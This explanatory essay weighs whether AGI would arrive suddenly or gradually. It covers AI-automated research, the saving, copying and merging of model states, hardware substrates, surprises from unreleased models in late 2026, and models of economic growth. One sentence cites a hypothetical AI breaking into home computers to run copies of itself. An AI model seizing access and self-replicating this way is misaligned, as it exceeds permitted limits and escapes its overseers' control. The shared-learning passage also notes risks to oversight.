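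The speed-up may already be large enough to meet a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The threshold is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

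Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a doubled growth rate doesn't show that p is above 1. The rate would also rise if AI were taking over a growing share of the work, as in the middle phase of Ord's curve. Either explanation could also account for the steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since February. Researchers could distinguish the two only once AI does nearly all the research. From then on, without more chips, progress would keep accelerating only if λ were still larger than β.

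## What a sudden arrival of AGI would look like

In one picture of sudden emergence, a mind appears on a new substrate (the physical medium that runs its computation), with a memory that people can freeze, copy and restart. Writers on digital minds have described most parts of this picture, but few claim that AGI will arrive this way.

*If Uploads Come First*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1994), comes closest to describing a sudden arrival. Hanson supposes that neuroscientists learn to model small units of the brain, such as single cells, well before they understand how a whole brain thinks. They could then record every unit and connection in one person's brain and run the combined model on a computer. He compares this to "porting" a program to another machine, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works. The resulting "upload" would have a human-level mind from the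 start. It could save backups, change bodies and copy itself, and each copy would already know how to do the original's job. Hanson therefore expects a "sharp transition" once creating uploads becomes profitable.

That prediction applies only if brain emulations come before human-level AI. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. Language models have made that order very unlikely.

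In *The Duplicator*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, imagines a machine that makes instant copies of people. He argues that such copying could make the economy grow explosively. His *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* extends the argument to simulated people, whom a computer could copy like any other software. The argument is about the effects of copying and doesn't require AGI to appear suddenly.

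AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints a 2014 list by Nick Bostrom, which includes easy copying and memory sharing. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) surveys similar advantages and considers a sudden takeoff possible. But he warns that arguing about it distracts people from digital minds that develop over years or decades, which could also be dangerous.

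### What a saved model contains

Today's AI systems already have three kinds of memory, all of which can be saved on a computer. The sizes below are for a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, that has read 100,000 tokens of text.

| Memory | What it holds | Size | Effect of losing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | What the model learned in training | 2 terabytes | The developer has to train the model again |
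| Working state | Intermediate results from the current conversation | 41 gigabytes | The model has to reread the conversation |
| External notes | Files, code and plans the AI has written | Varies | The AI may have to redo the work |

The working state saves time by storing numbers that the model calculates for each token it reads and will need again when it reads or writes later ones. If the model has 100 layers and keeps 2,048 numbers per layer, the working state takes up about 0.4 megabytes per token. The model can rebuild all of it from the text, which takes up less than a megabyte in total.

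A computer pauses an AI by saving these three things and no longer producing tokens. The AI can continue from the same state a second or a year later. Its next words may still differ from what they would have been without the pause, because models usually choose words partly at random, and tiny rounding differences between chips can change the choice when two words are almost equally likely.

### Copying is easy and merging is hard

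If an AI makes mistakes in a long task, people can also restore it to a state saved before the first one. Sotala describes a suggestion that an owner could let an upload work until it got tired, then replace it with a snapshot from when it was fresh.

Branching means starting several copies from one saved state. An AI might read a 500-page legal file once, and then 100 copies could each try a different argument without rereading it. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson predicts that emulated workers would do most of their work through "spurs", copies that exist for a few hours and then end or retire. This would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but the original worker would learn nothing from the task. AI agents already do something similar when they start helper agents and keep only their reports.

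Copying a model to another machine takes as long as sending a large file. A two-terabyte model is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so a 100-gigabit-per-second link can send it in 160 seconds. If every machine that has the model keeps sending it to new machines, the number of copies doubles every 160 seconds, and a thousand machines have it in under half an hour. By comparison, Sotala notes that a child takes two or three decades to become a productive worker.

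The copies start out identical but then learn different things, and combining what they have learned is much harder than making the copies. A computer can easily gather their external notes in one place, although the notes may contradict each other. Working states are harder to combine, so usually one copy reads both transcripts, which takes time and uses up space in its working memory.

Combining the weights of separately trained copies can fail. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and both weights start at 1. Two copies separately learn to turn 1 into 4. One raises its first weight to 4 and the other raises its second, so both give the right answer. Averaging their weights produces a network with two weights of 2.5, which turns 1 into 6.25 instead of 4.

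Developers avoid this during training by combining the changes after every small step, before the copies can drift apart. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says digital minds have a great advantage because thousands of identical copies can study different data and share what they learn by averaging their weight changes. He thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

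Averaging the copies' changes works less well for lessons that only one copy has learned. If one copy in 1,000 discovers something useful, the average contains only a thousandth of its change. Adding all the changes together avoids this dilution, but lessons from different copies may interfere with each other. A safer method is to train a single model on all the copies' experiences and then copy that model, but this takes far longer than sending a file.

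Bostrom imagines a billion copies of an AI program that synchronise their databases so that each knows everything the others learned in the previous hour. He adds that this requires a standard format for memories, which the first brain emulations wouldn't have. Two people who know the same fact presumably store it in different patterns of connections between neurons.

### Other substrates

Moving a digital mind to a different kind of digital chip is also routine. Anthropic, for example, runs its Claude models on chips designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Engineers have to adapt the low-level software and check that rounding differences don't cause problems, but they don't have to retrain the model. The move doesn't make the model more intelligent, though it may make it faster or cheaper to run.

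A digital chip stores numbers as exact ones and zeros, while an analogue chip represents them with a physical quantity such as a voltage and uses the physics of its circuits to do arithmetic. This can save a great deal of energy, but no two analogue chips are exactly alike. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that small manufacturing variations affect the results, and that a network can learn to work around them. If a part that should multiply by 1 actually multiplies by 1.03, training adjusts the rest of the network to compensate. The same settings would then give wrong answers on another chip whose part multiplies by 0.98.

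Hinton calls this kind of computation "mortal", because what the device has learned dies with it. Another device can learn by imitating its answers, but he describes this as slow and painful. He also points out that backpropagation, the standard way to train digital networks, works much better at large scale than any method yet found for analogue hardware.

An analogue model's mortality need not be total, because engineers could train a digital model to imitate it, or send test signals through each part and work out roughly what it does. An analogue AGI would be valuable enough to justify the effort, but nobody could copy it to a thousand machines in half an hour. Analogue hardware saves energy by giving up the exact copying that makes a digital mind easy to freeze and multiply, so low energy use and rapid copying are hard to combine.

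| Substrate | Whether people can save and copy the mind | State of the technology in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital AI chips | Yes, exactly | They run all the leading models |
| Digital neuromorphic chips | Yes, exactly in principle | Mostly research systems |
| Analogue chips | Only approximately | Prototypes and small specialised uses |
| Living neurons | No | Small laboratory cultures |
| Brain emulation on digital chips | Yes, once the scan is finished | Wiring diagrams of small brains, but no human emulation |

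Neuromorphic chips imitate the layout of the brain by keeping memory and calculation close together. Some are analogue, but many are digital. Intel's Hala Point, a digital research system from 2024, has about 1.15 billion artificial neurons.

Work with living neurons is at a much earlier stage. In 2022 researchers reported that a dish of about 800,000 neurons had learned to play a simple version of the video game *Pong*, and companies now sell similar cultures on chips for research. Living neurons use very little energy, but no instrument can copy all the connections between them into another dish.

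Brain emulation is the best argument for a jump, because its makers would copy a working design without having to understand it. A nearly finished emulation might also be useless. Hanson expects that an emulation with a small flaw, such as poor hormonal regulation of emotions, would probably go mad. The last improvement in scanning could then take emulation from useless to human-level.

But brain emulation has a long way to go. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, or roughly 600,000 times as many. If the number of neurons researchers could map doubled every year, getting from the fly to a human would take about 19 years. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what an emulation needs, such as how each cell responds to its inputs. AI could speed this work up enormously, but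 an AI able to do so might already be close to AGI.

### How many copies could run

A company that trained an AGI on digital chips could use the same chips to run it. If the chips performed 10²⁶ operations during a 100-day training run, they averaged about 1.16 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

The cost of running one copy depends on its size and speed. A model performs roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter it uses. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token. If the trillion-parameter model uses 100 billion per token and produces 100 tokens a second, it needs 2 × 10¹³ operations a second, and

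number of copies = 1.16 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (2 × 10¹³) ≈ 580,000

If the model used all trillion parameters for every token, the same chips could run only 58,000 copies.

Both figures hold only if the chips run the model as efficiently as they trained it and have enough memory. The second condition is doubtful. If each chip contributes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the company has about 29,000 chips. With 192 gigabytes each, they hold 5.6 million gigabytes. A copy with 100,000 tokens in its context needs 41 gigabytes for its working state, so the chips could hold at most 136,000 such copies, even if the model's weights took up no space. With only 10,000 tokens per copy, memory would no longer be the main limit.

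Sotala made an early estimate of this kind and got 12,000. He imagined an AI that broke into as many home computers as the best hackers of the time could, each 100 times as powerful as a home computer in 2012. He assumed that a mind needs 10¹³ operations a second, which is close to the figure used here. His estimate differs from the one here mostly because an AI company's cluster would be about 100 times as powerful as his network of hacked computers.

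A copy can work 168 hours a week, so 136,000 copies would work as many hours as about 570,000 full-time employees. They would be less useful than that many people for some kinds of work, because they would tend to share blind spots. If each of 580 independent researchers has a 1 per cent chance of noticing an idea, the chance that at least one does is 99.7 per cent, but identical copies might all miss it. Hanson expects the same problem with uploads in trades that depend on creativity.

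### Whether copying could cause a jump

People have been able to save and copy every language model from GPT-2 in 2019 onward. Over those years, AI capability rose without anything like a large discontinuity, so the ability to save and copy models can't explain why progress would suddenly change.

AI Impacts uses "deployment scaling" to mean the argument that the first AGI would soon become a huge number of AGIs. It replies much as it does to the chip-overhang argument. Most products, especially software, take much less work to reproduce than to design, so if this caused discontinuities, they would be everywhere. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers without causing a discontinuity because those computers already had audio players.

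Suppose a company runs 500,000 copies of an AI and replaces them with a version that does 11 per cent more work. The company's total output rises by 11 per cent, the same percentage as with 500 copies, although the absolute gain is larger. But if the old version couldn't do a certain job at all and the new one can, the company goes from zero workers in that job to 500,000. The jump happens because the new version crossed a threshold, and its size depends on the number of copies.

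AI Impacts accepts that if someone developed human-level AGI while other software was much worse, the AGI would quickly spread to a lot of hardware. But such an AGI would already be a discontinuity by other measures.

AI Impacts says that people adopt new software gradually because what they have is nearly as good. This part of the reply is weaker for AI than for audio players, because an AI company doesn't have to persuade any customers before it uses a new model on its own chips, and it could replace every copy in an afternoon.

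A new ability can spread quickly in AI because models can be copied. Alcock and Brown flew across the Atlantic in 1919, but regular transatlantic passenger flights by aeroplane didn't begin until 1939. People had to design and build each generation of aircraft in between. An AI model with a new ability could be running on thousands of machines the same day, though customers, regulators and a shortage of chips might still slow its wider use.

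Brain emulation is the exception. Human minds are already intelligent but nobody can copy them, so the first good emulation would be the first human-level mind that could be copied.

### Learning shared between copies

Copying might matter more if models could keep learning after release. Whether or not continual learning is the missing part of AGI, sharing what each copy learns across many copies would change what happens after a release.

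Suppose a person needs two years, or about 4,000 working hours, to become good at a job. A thousand copies of an AI model that perfectly shared what they learned would collect 4,000 hours of experience in four hours. If sharing were only 1 per cent as effective, they would need 400 hours, or about 17 days of continuous work. A model that was mediocre at a job when it was released could become an expert within a month.

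Running more copies of an AI doesn't speed up every kind of learning. Even a thousand managers would have to wait a year to find out whether a new employee stays that long. Sharing what the copies learn would help most with short tasks that give quick feedback, which are often the ones AI is already good at.

It would also make AI harder to check. A company can test a model with fixed weights before release and know that customers will get the same model. If the weights changed every hour, the test results might no longer apply a few days later. One copy's mistake, or something a malicious user had taught it, could also spread to all the others. A cautious company would test each update before sharing it, which would slow learning but keep a safe checkpoint to go back to.

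Capability could then rise between releases, perhaps steeply. The rise could still be continuous, with the largest gains in the first weeks as the copies learned the easiest lessons.

### Surprises from unreleased models

The public can experience a jump even when there is none inside the company. Suppose a developer's models gain 14 points a year on the ECI at a steady rate. If it releases a new model every six months, customers see no change for half a year and then a step of 7 points. If it skips a release, they see a step of 14 points after a year. Two events in late 2026 came from models that the public couldn't use.

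On 8 September OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" and produce infinite speeds. This resolved one of the six open Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The agents took 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). OpenAI describes the model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" and puts the cost in the millions of dollars in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

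The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on the problem, according to more OpenAI figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. That is 13 million tokens per agent, or about 41 a second. At the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which may not reflect what the internal model costs, those tokens would cost about $6.5 million. If the internal model was the same size as the imaginary model above, 10,000 copies at that speed would use less than 1 per cent of the imaginary company's computing power. They would take up about 7 per cent of its memory if each held 100,000 tokens of context. A developer might therefore be able to run many more agents than the team that looked enormous to mathematicians.

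OpenAI's researchers started on 1 September because they had heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, and they finished checking the proof on 6 September. The same model might have succeeded earlier if they had tried earlier, so the date of the announcement is weak evidence of when the ability appeared. An incomplete proof also doesn't count as a solution, so OpenAI would have had nothing to announce if a model had completed only 90 per cent of the argument.

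The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem with AI, were also close to a solution. Buckmaster disputes OpenAI's account of where the method came from, and OpenAI denies having seen their work. In November the two released their own proof of a version without the outside force that OpenAI's result requires, as Terence Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). That two groups got similar results suggests that AI in general had become good enough, and that OpenAI's model was not far ahead of other models.

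The second surprise concerned encryption. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models "in recent months", had independently discovered flaws in part of the cryptography used to secure the internet. Because the flaws are mathematical, they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies say the public faces no immediate threat and the newer post-quantum standards are unaffected.

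The companies had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The public saw the government react before it learned why: on 2 December the National Security Agency urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, and the companies explained their part in this three days later. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that conflicting warnings rattled markets during those three days. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, neither company will publish its methods, though both plan to switch their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027.

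A sudden break in a code is weak evidence of a sudden gain in intelligence, because a clever idea from a person or an AI can make a code vastly easier to break. The designer of a cipher called Nimbus expected an attacker to need up to 2¹²⁸ attempts, but a human cryptanalyst found a method that took about 2¹⁰ steps. Breaks this large are much rarer for codes that experts have attacked for decades, which makes the new result more impressive. But two companies found weaknesses at around the same time, so it again looks as if several models passed a threshold together.

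Together, the two cases show that the public can be days behind on a mathematical proof and months behind on something dangerous. They don't prove that progress inside the companies was smooth, because outsiders haven't seen enough of the unreleased models' records.

### From the laboratory to the public

A sudden arrival of AGI would probably begin with test scores far above the forecast, after a training run finished or a researcher tried a new method. Staff would doubt the scores and first look for a mistake, since leaked answers and faulty scoring are much more common than breakthroughs. They would repeat the tests with new questions and give the model long tasks that no earlier model could do. These checks might take days or weeks, and outsiders would notice nothing.

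Once the staff were convinced, the company could copy the model across its chips within hours. It could use the copies for many things, including work on a successor, but would have to take the chips from other work. Customers might see slower service, lower usage limits or a postponed release. Ordinary chip shortages have the same effects, so these signs alone would be weak evidence of AGI.

The company would also have to decide whom to tell. The cryptography case suggests that the government would hear early, at least if the model could do something dangerous. Rivals might also hear, through rumours. OpenAI's attempt on the Navier–Stokes problem began with a rumour about people outside the company, and a rumour of AGI would spread at least as fast.

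The public might then see some of the effects before the explanation. Solutions to old problems in unrelated fields might appear within weeks of one another, or governments might issue urgent advice without fully explaining why. A formal announcement would follow, perhaps with access for a few organisations, as with Claude Mythos. General release would come last, if it came at all. Even then, most people's jobs might be the same the next morning, because employers need time to reorganise and the company would have a limited number of chips.

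In a scenario like Byrnes's, where the new method needs very little compute, there might be even fewer visible signs. A small team could train the system without a large cluster or an unusual electricity bill, then run a great many copies on ordinary hardware.

If AGI arrived gradually instead, several companies would have similar systems within months of each other, and each release would do a few more jobs without help. By the time one system could do the full range of human cognitive work, AI would already be doing a large share of it. No single week would stand out as the turning point, so people would disagree about whether AGI had arrived, and historians might have to choose a date arbitrarily.

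| Sign | Sudden arrival | Gradual arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Scores inside the company | Far above forecasts, so staff suspect an error | Close to forecasts |
| New abilities | Many unrelated ones at once | A few with each release |
| Rival companies | Possibly far behind | Similar systems within months |
| Use of AI beforehand | Small compared with what the new system could do | Already large and growing |
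| Public argument | What to do about one system | Whether AGI is already here |

The most informative of these signs is the range of new abilities. The Navier–Stokes proof and the cryptographic weaknesses were both mathematical, and AI was already improving quickly at mathematics. The evidence for a sudden arrival of AGI would be much stronger if one unreleased model could also run a company, manage a building site's plans and train new staff, when the model before it could do none of these.

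Gradual progress can look sudden from outside if it is fast enough or if the company keeps it secret. Without scores from internal models, a company that had improved steadily in secret for a year would look much the same as one that had made a breakthrough the week before. The best way to tell them apart is to compare those scores by the models' training dates. METR had access to some such scores at Anthropic, and they fit a faster rate of progress better than a single leap.

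## Whether economic growth would speed up, explode or jump once

AI ability and economic output can follow different curves. Suppose a drug takes four years to design and six to test. If an AI could design it in an afternoon, the total would fall from ten years to about six, because doctors would still have to follow patients for years to learn whether the drug is safe. Better AI could shorten this further only if it also changed how people test drugs.

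Energy is another limit. If output grew 30 per cent a year and the energy needed per unit fell 2 per cent a year, energy use would still double in just under three years. Power stations often take longer than that to plan and build.

Even if AGI arrived suddenly, economic growth might not speed up suddenly. Output could jump once and then grow at its old rate. Growth could also settle at a permanently faster rate, or keep accelerating. Economists disagree about which to expect, partly because they disagree about the shape of growth so far.

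### Two centuries of steady growth

American output per person has grown by an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, as Roodman notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). At that rate it doubles about every 41 years. Railways, electricity and computers all spread during this period, and none changed the long-run rate much. AI might be the next invention to keep growth at its usual pace.

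Charles Jones has an explanation for this steadiness. Ideas get harder to find, but a growing number of researchers makes up for it:

growth rate of technology = growth rate of the research workforce ÷ β

As in the equation for AI research, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the workforce grows by 1 per cent a year, technology improves by 2 per cent a year. If the workforce stopped growing, progress would slow towards zero. Roodman finds it puzzling that population growth could be the source of America's steady economic growth, because population growth there fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s.

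Even the assumption that growth holds at a steady percentage is open to dispute. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) studied total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. They found strong evidence across countries and periods that it rises by a constant amount rather than a constant percentage. If productivity rises by 2 a year, for example, it grows by 2 per cent a year when it is at 100 but by only 1 per cent when it reaches 200.

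### Growth that speeds up with size

Economic growth has sped up enormously over thousands of years. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) explains this with a feedback loop between population and technology. Any number of people can use the same idea, and each person has some chance of inventing something, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. For most of history, better technology mainly allowed more people to survive instead of making each person richer, so a larger population grew faster.

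In the simplest version, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size (B is 1 in Roodman's growth formula), so dividing the growth rate by the population should always give the same number. The first three columns below come from Kremer's data, and each growth rate is the average up to the next date in his series.

| Year | Population | Yearly growth | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
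| 5000 BC | 5 million | 0.034% | 6.7 points |
| 1000 BC | 50 million | 0.14% | 2.8 points |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% | 0.33 points |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.59 points |
| 1700 | 610 million | 0.33% | 0.54 points |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 0.51 points |
| 1960 | 3 billion | 2.0% | 0.67 points |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 0.41 points |

The last column changes very little from 1500 to 1960, although population grew sevenfold. Before 1500 it varies by a factor of 20. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that technology advanced faster in those that started with more people.

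The loop weakened in the twentieth century, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. In 1960 the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended a curve of this kind and predicted, evidently as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) uses total world output instead of population, because output is a better guide to how much people can invest in new ideas. Its series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, which is 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and reaches $73.6 trillion in 2019 (both in 1990 prices). Roodman fits a hyperbolic model with random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention can shift the economy's whole later path. His best estimate of B is 0.55, which means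 each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46 per cent.

Most of the historical output figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. But when Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the model predicts, and since 1990 it has been slower and steadier.

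The median date at which the fitted model reaches infinity is 2047. Roodman takes this as a sign that growth is unstable and not as a literal forecast. On a hyperbolic curve,

growth rate = 1 ÷ (B × years left)

so a curve heading for 2047 would have the world economy growing by almost 9 per cent a year in 2026. From 2000 to 2019, world output doubled, which is only about 3.7 per cent a year. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-term accelerating trend.

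### A series of faster eras

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes the history of world output as a few long periods of exponential growth. Hanson fitted three exponentials to 54 estimates of output covering two million years, with an extra parameter for how sharply each period gave way to the next.

| Era | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
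| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Each era grew more than 100 times as fast as the one before. If growth sped up by a similar factor in the next era, the world economy would double about every one to two weeks. Hanson's model has an average error of 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, but it should fit better because it has more adjustable numbers.

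The forecast relies on very few past transitions, one of which is from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human hunting societies. The model also predicted that output in the industrial era would by now be approaching a doubling time of 6.3 years, but the last full doubling took 19 years.

Hanson's account of how a new era begins is more useful than his forecast. A fast-growing activity can exist inside the old economy for a long time before it is large enough to affect the total. Suppose a fully automated sector makes up 1 per cent of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 2 per cent. The economy would grow by 3 per cent in the first year, 6 per cent in the third, 15 per cent in the fifth and 38 per cent in the seventh, even though neither sector's growth rate changes. The same could happen with AI if people keep wanting more of what the automated sector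 makes.

### How reliable the ancient figures are

Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity* finds that much of the data behind these models is close to worthless. Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC appear to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

Fairly small errors in population estimates can reverse the conclusion that growth sped up. Kremer's figures have population rising from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, which implies that it doubled about every 1,850 years before AD 1 and every 1,130 years afterwards. But if 255 million people were alive in AD 1, 50% more than Kremer's figure, the doubling times are about 1,670 and 2,040 years, which means growth slowed down.

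Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up around the industrial revolution. He finds almost no evidence that this continued an older hyperbolic trend, and thinks a one-time transition fits at least as well. If the transition happened only once, there would be less reason to expect another acceleration.

Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, agrees that the ancient data are very poor but argues that discarding them removes evidence against steady acceleration as well as evidence for it. The better data, from 1500 onward, clearly show growth speeding up. Roodman, commenting on the same essay, adds that Garfinkel mostly tests whether B is 1, although any value above 0 would lead to an explosion. Roodman is open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, and gives significant weight to the possibility that these episodes are all over. Karnofsky, who has used the accelerating trend in his own arguments,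 calls it a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the data in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*.

The history of economic growth is good evidence that growth rates can change a great deal, but it only weakly supports any particular curve and can't be used to predict when the next change will come.

### How AI could restore the loop

In the old loop, ideas raised output, output supported more people, and those people had more ideas. Rich countries no longer turn extra output into more people, but they could turn it into chips and robots. If these can do what workers and researchers do, the loop would start again.

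Roodman illustrates how powerful the loop can be with a simple economy that starts with one unit each of labour, machines, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling the first three inputs doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again. In each generation, people invest enough to increase every input by that generation's starting output. The table extends the example by one generation and compares it with an economy in which technology never improves.

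| Generation | Output with fixed technology | Output with improving technology |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,764 |

The first economy grows exponentially. In the second, output rises 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold. Both economies need labour to grow along with everything else, so the fall in birth rates matters a great deal and AI workers could matter too.

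*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, considers an economy in which machines produce all goods without human labour. If each $1 of machines produces 40 cents of output a year, people invest half of that output, and 5 per cent of the machines wear out each year, the economy grows by 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 15 per cent a year. If technology is fixed, that rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If technology improves at a steady rate, the 40 cents becomes 50 and then 60, so growth keeps speeding up, but output stays finite at every date. Output in the model can become infinite in finite time only if machines also do the research and ideas don't get harder to find too quickly.

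Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, ask whether AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold, from around 3 per cent a year to around 30. They give three reasons why it might. People could increase the number of AI workers along with the number of machines, which would restore the old loop between output and the number of workers. The number of AI workers could also grow far faster than a human population can. And if companies automated a large share of all work within a short period, output would rise sharply as they did so.

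They then examine nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, and conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth. But they also argue against being highly confident that it will happen, because nobody knows how strictly governments will regulate AI or how quickly people can increase the supply of energy and other inputs.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) turns this kind of argument into a simulation that anyone can run with their own assumptions. One part relates spending on compute and better algorithms to AI ability, a second relates that ability to the share of work AI can do, and a third is a growth model in which people decide how much output to invest. Investing very quickly costs extra, which slows the feedback between AI progress and economic growth. Because users can change the assumptions, the simulation is better for finding out which ones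 matter than for predicting a growth rate.

### When one kind of work holds back the rest

An economy that needs several kinds of work at once can gain little from extreme progress in one of them. Suppose output depends equally on two kinds of task, such as writing software and constructing buildings. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is 0, the two are needed in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The higher it is, the more easily more of one can make up for less of the other.

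Let a and b be the amounts of each kind of work, both starting at 1. Then

with an elasticity of 0.5: output = 2 ÷ (1/a + 1/b)

with an elasticity of 1: output = √(a × b)

If AI makes the first kind of task 100 times as productive, a becomes 100. With an elasticity of 0.5, output is 2 ÷ (0.01 + 1), or 1.98. With an elasticity of 1, it is the square root of 100, or 10.

| Productivity in the first kind of task | Output, elasticity 0.5 | The same, if workers can change jobs | Output, elasticity 1 |
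|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.31 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 3.31 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 3.92 | 100 |
| no limit | 2 | 4 | no limit |

In the second column, output can at most double, however good AI becomes. In the third, workers can move from the tasks that AI has made easy to the others, which raises the maximum to four times the starting level. Moving workers makes no difference when the elasticity is 1, because an even split is already best.

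With an elasticity of 0.5, AI brings a one-time rise in output and no lasting rise in growth. If the 1.98-fold rise took ten years, it would add about 7 percentage points to annual growth during that decade. Someone halfway through might reasonably think growth had permanently sped up.

The history of farming is a good reason to take low elasticities seriously. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent do now. Each farmer now produces far more, but people can eat only so much, so further gains in farming do little for the economy as a whole.

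The calculation assumes AI never learns to do the second kind of task. If AI instead takes over half of the remaining human tasks every decade and does them at almost no cost, then with an elasticity of 0.5 and workers staying in their jobs, output doubles every decade, or grows about 7 per cent a year. This is ordinary exponential growth. Aghion and colleagues also found that steady automation of the remaining tasks can produce a constant growth rate.

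AGI can by definition do all cognitive work, so any remaining tasks would be mostly physical. The possible increase in output would then depend largely on robots and on whether people could expand the supply of energy, land and materials.

### How quickly people and companies adopt AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and the spread of those products. Invention can be very fast while products spread slowly, because their spread depends on how quickly people change their habits, organisations and laws. The delay is longest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

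Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the factory around the flow of work, and retrained people. This took roughly forty years.

AGI might not need that kind of reorganisation. A new remote employee reads the company's documents, joins its meetings and asks questions, and the company doesn't have to rebuild its offices first. An AI that could do the same would fit into existing jobs. It could also plan any reorganisation that was needed, write the new software and train the staff. Past technologies spread slowly partly because people had to do this work themselves. Software companies have already changed how they look for vulnerabilities within months of getting a more capable model.

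This reply is convincing for work done on a computer. It is less convincing as a reason to think that AI could speed up the decisions of regulators or cautious customers. New companies built around AI could avoid the habits of existing ones, but they would also need time to replace them. A firm with 1 per cent of a market, whose share grows by 50 per cent a year, needs almost ten years to reach half of the market.

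As Roodman points out, adoption delays would keep output finite, much as a minimum length for each round of AI research would, but growth could still be very fast.

### The American economy in 2026

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to official statistics in BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) puts the average since 1947 well below that, at 3.1 per cent. But a single quarter is weak evidence of a trend, because growth varies widely from quarter to quarter. Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports growth of 4 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 and only 0.2 per cent in the fourth.

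Building data centres counts as economic output straight away, even if nobody ever uses them, but using AI raises output only if people produce more or better things with it. Explosive growth would require gains from using AI, because construction spending can't grow faster than the economy forever.

Investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent in the third quarter, according to *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026), an article on the first official estimate. Software investment grew at 9.6 per cent. But Econbrowser considers the net contribution of AI investment to GDP more modest than the spending suggests, because GDP subtracts imports. When an American company buys $100 million of imported chips, investment and imports both rise by $100 million, and GDP doesn't change.

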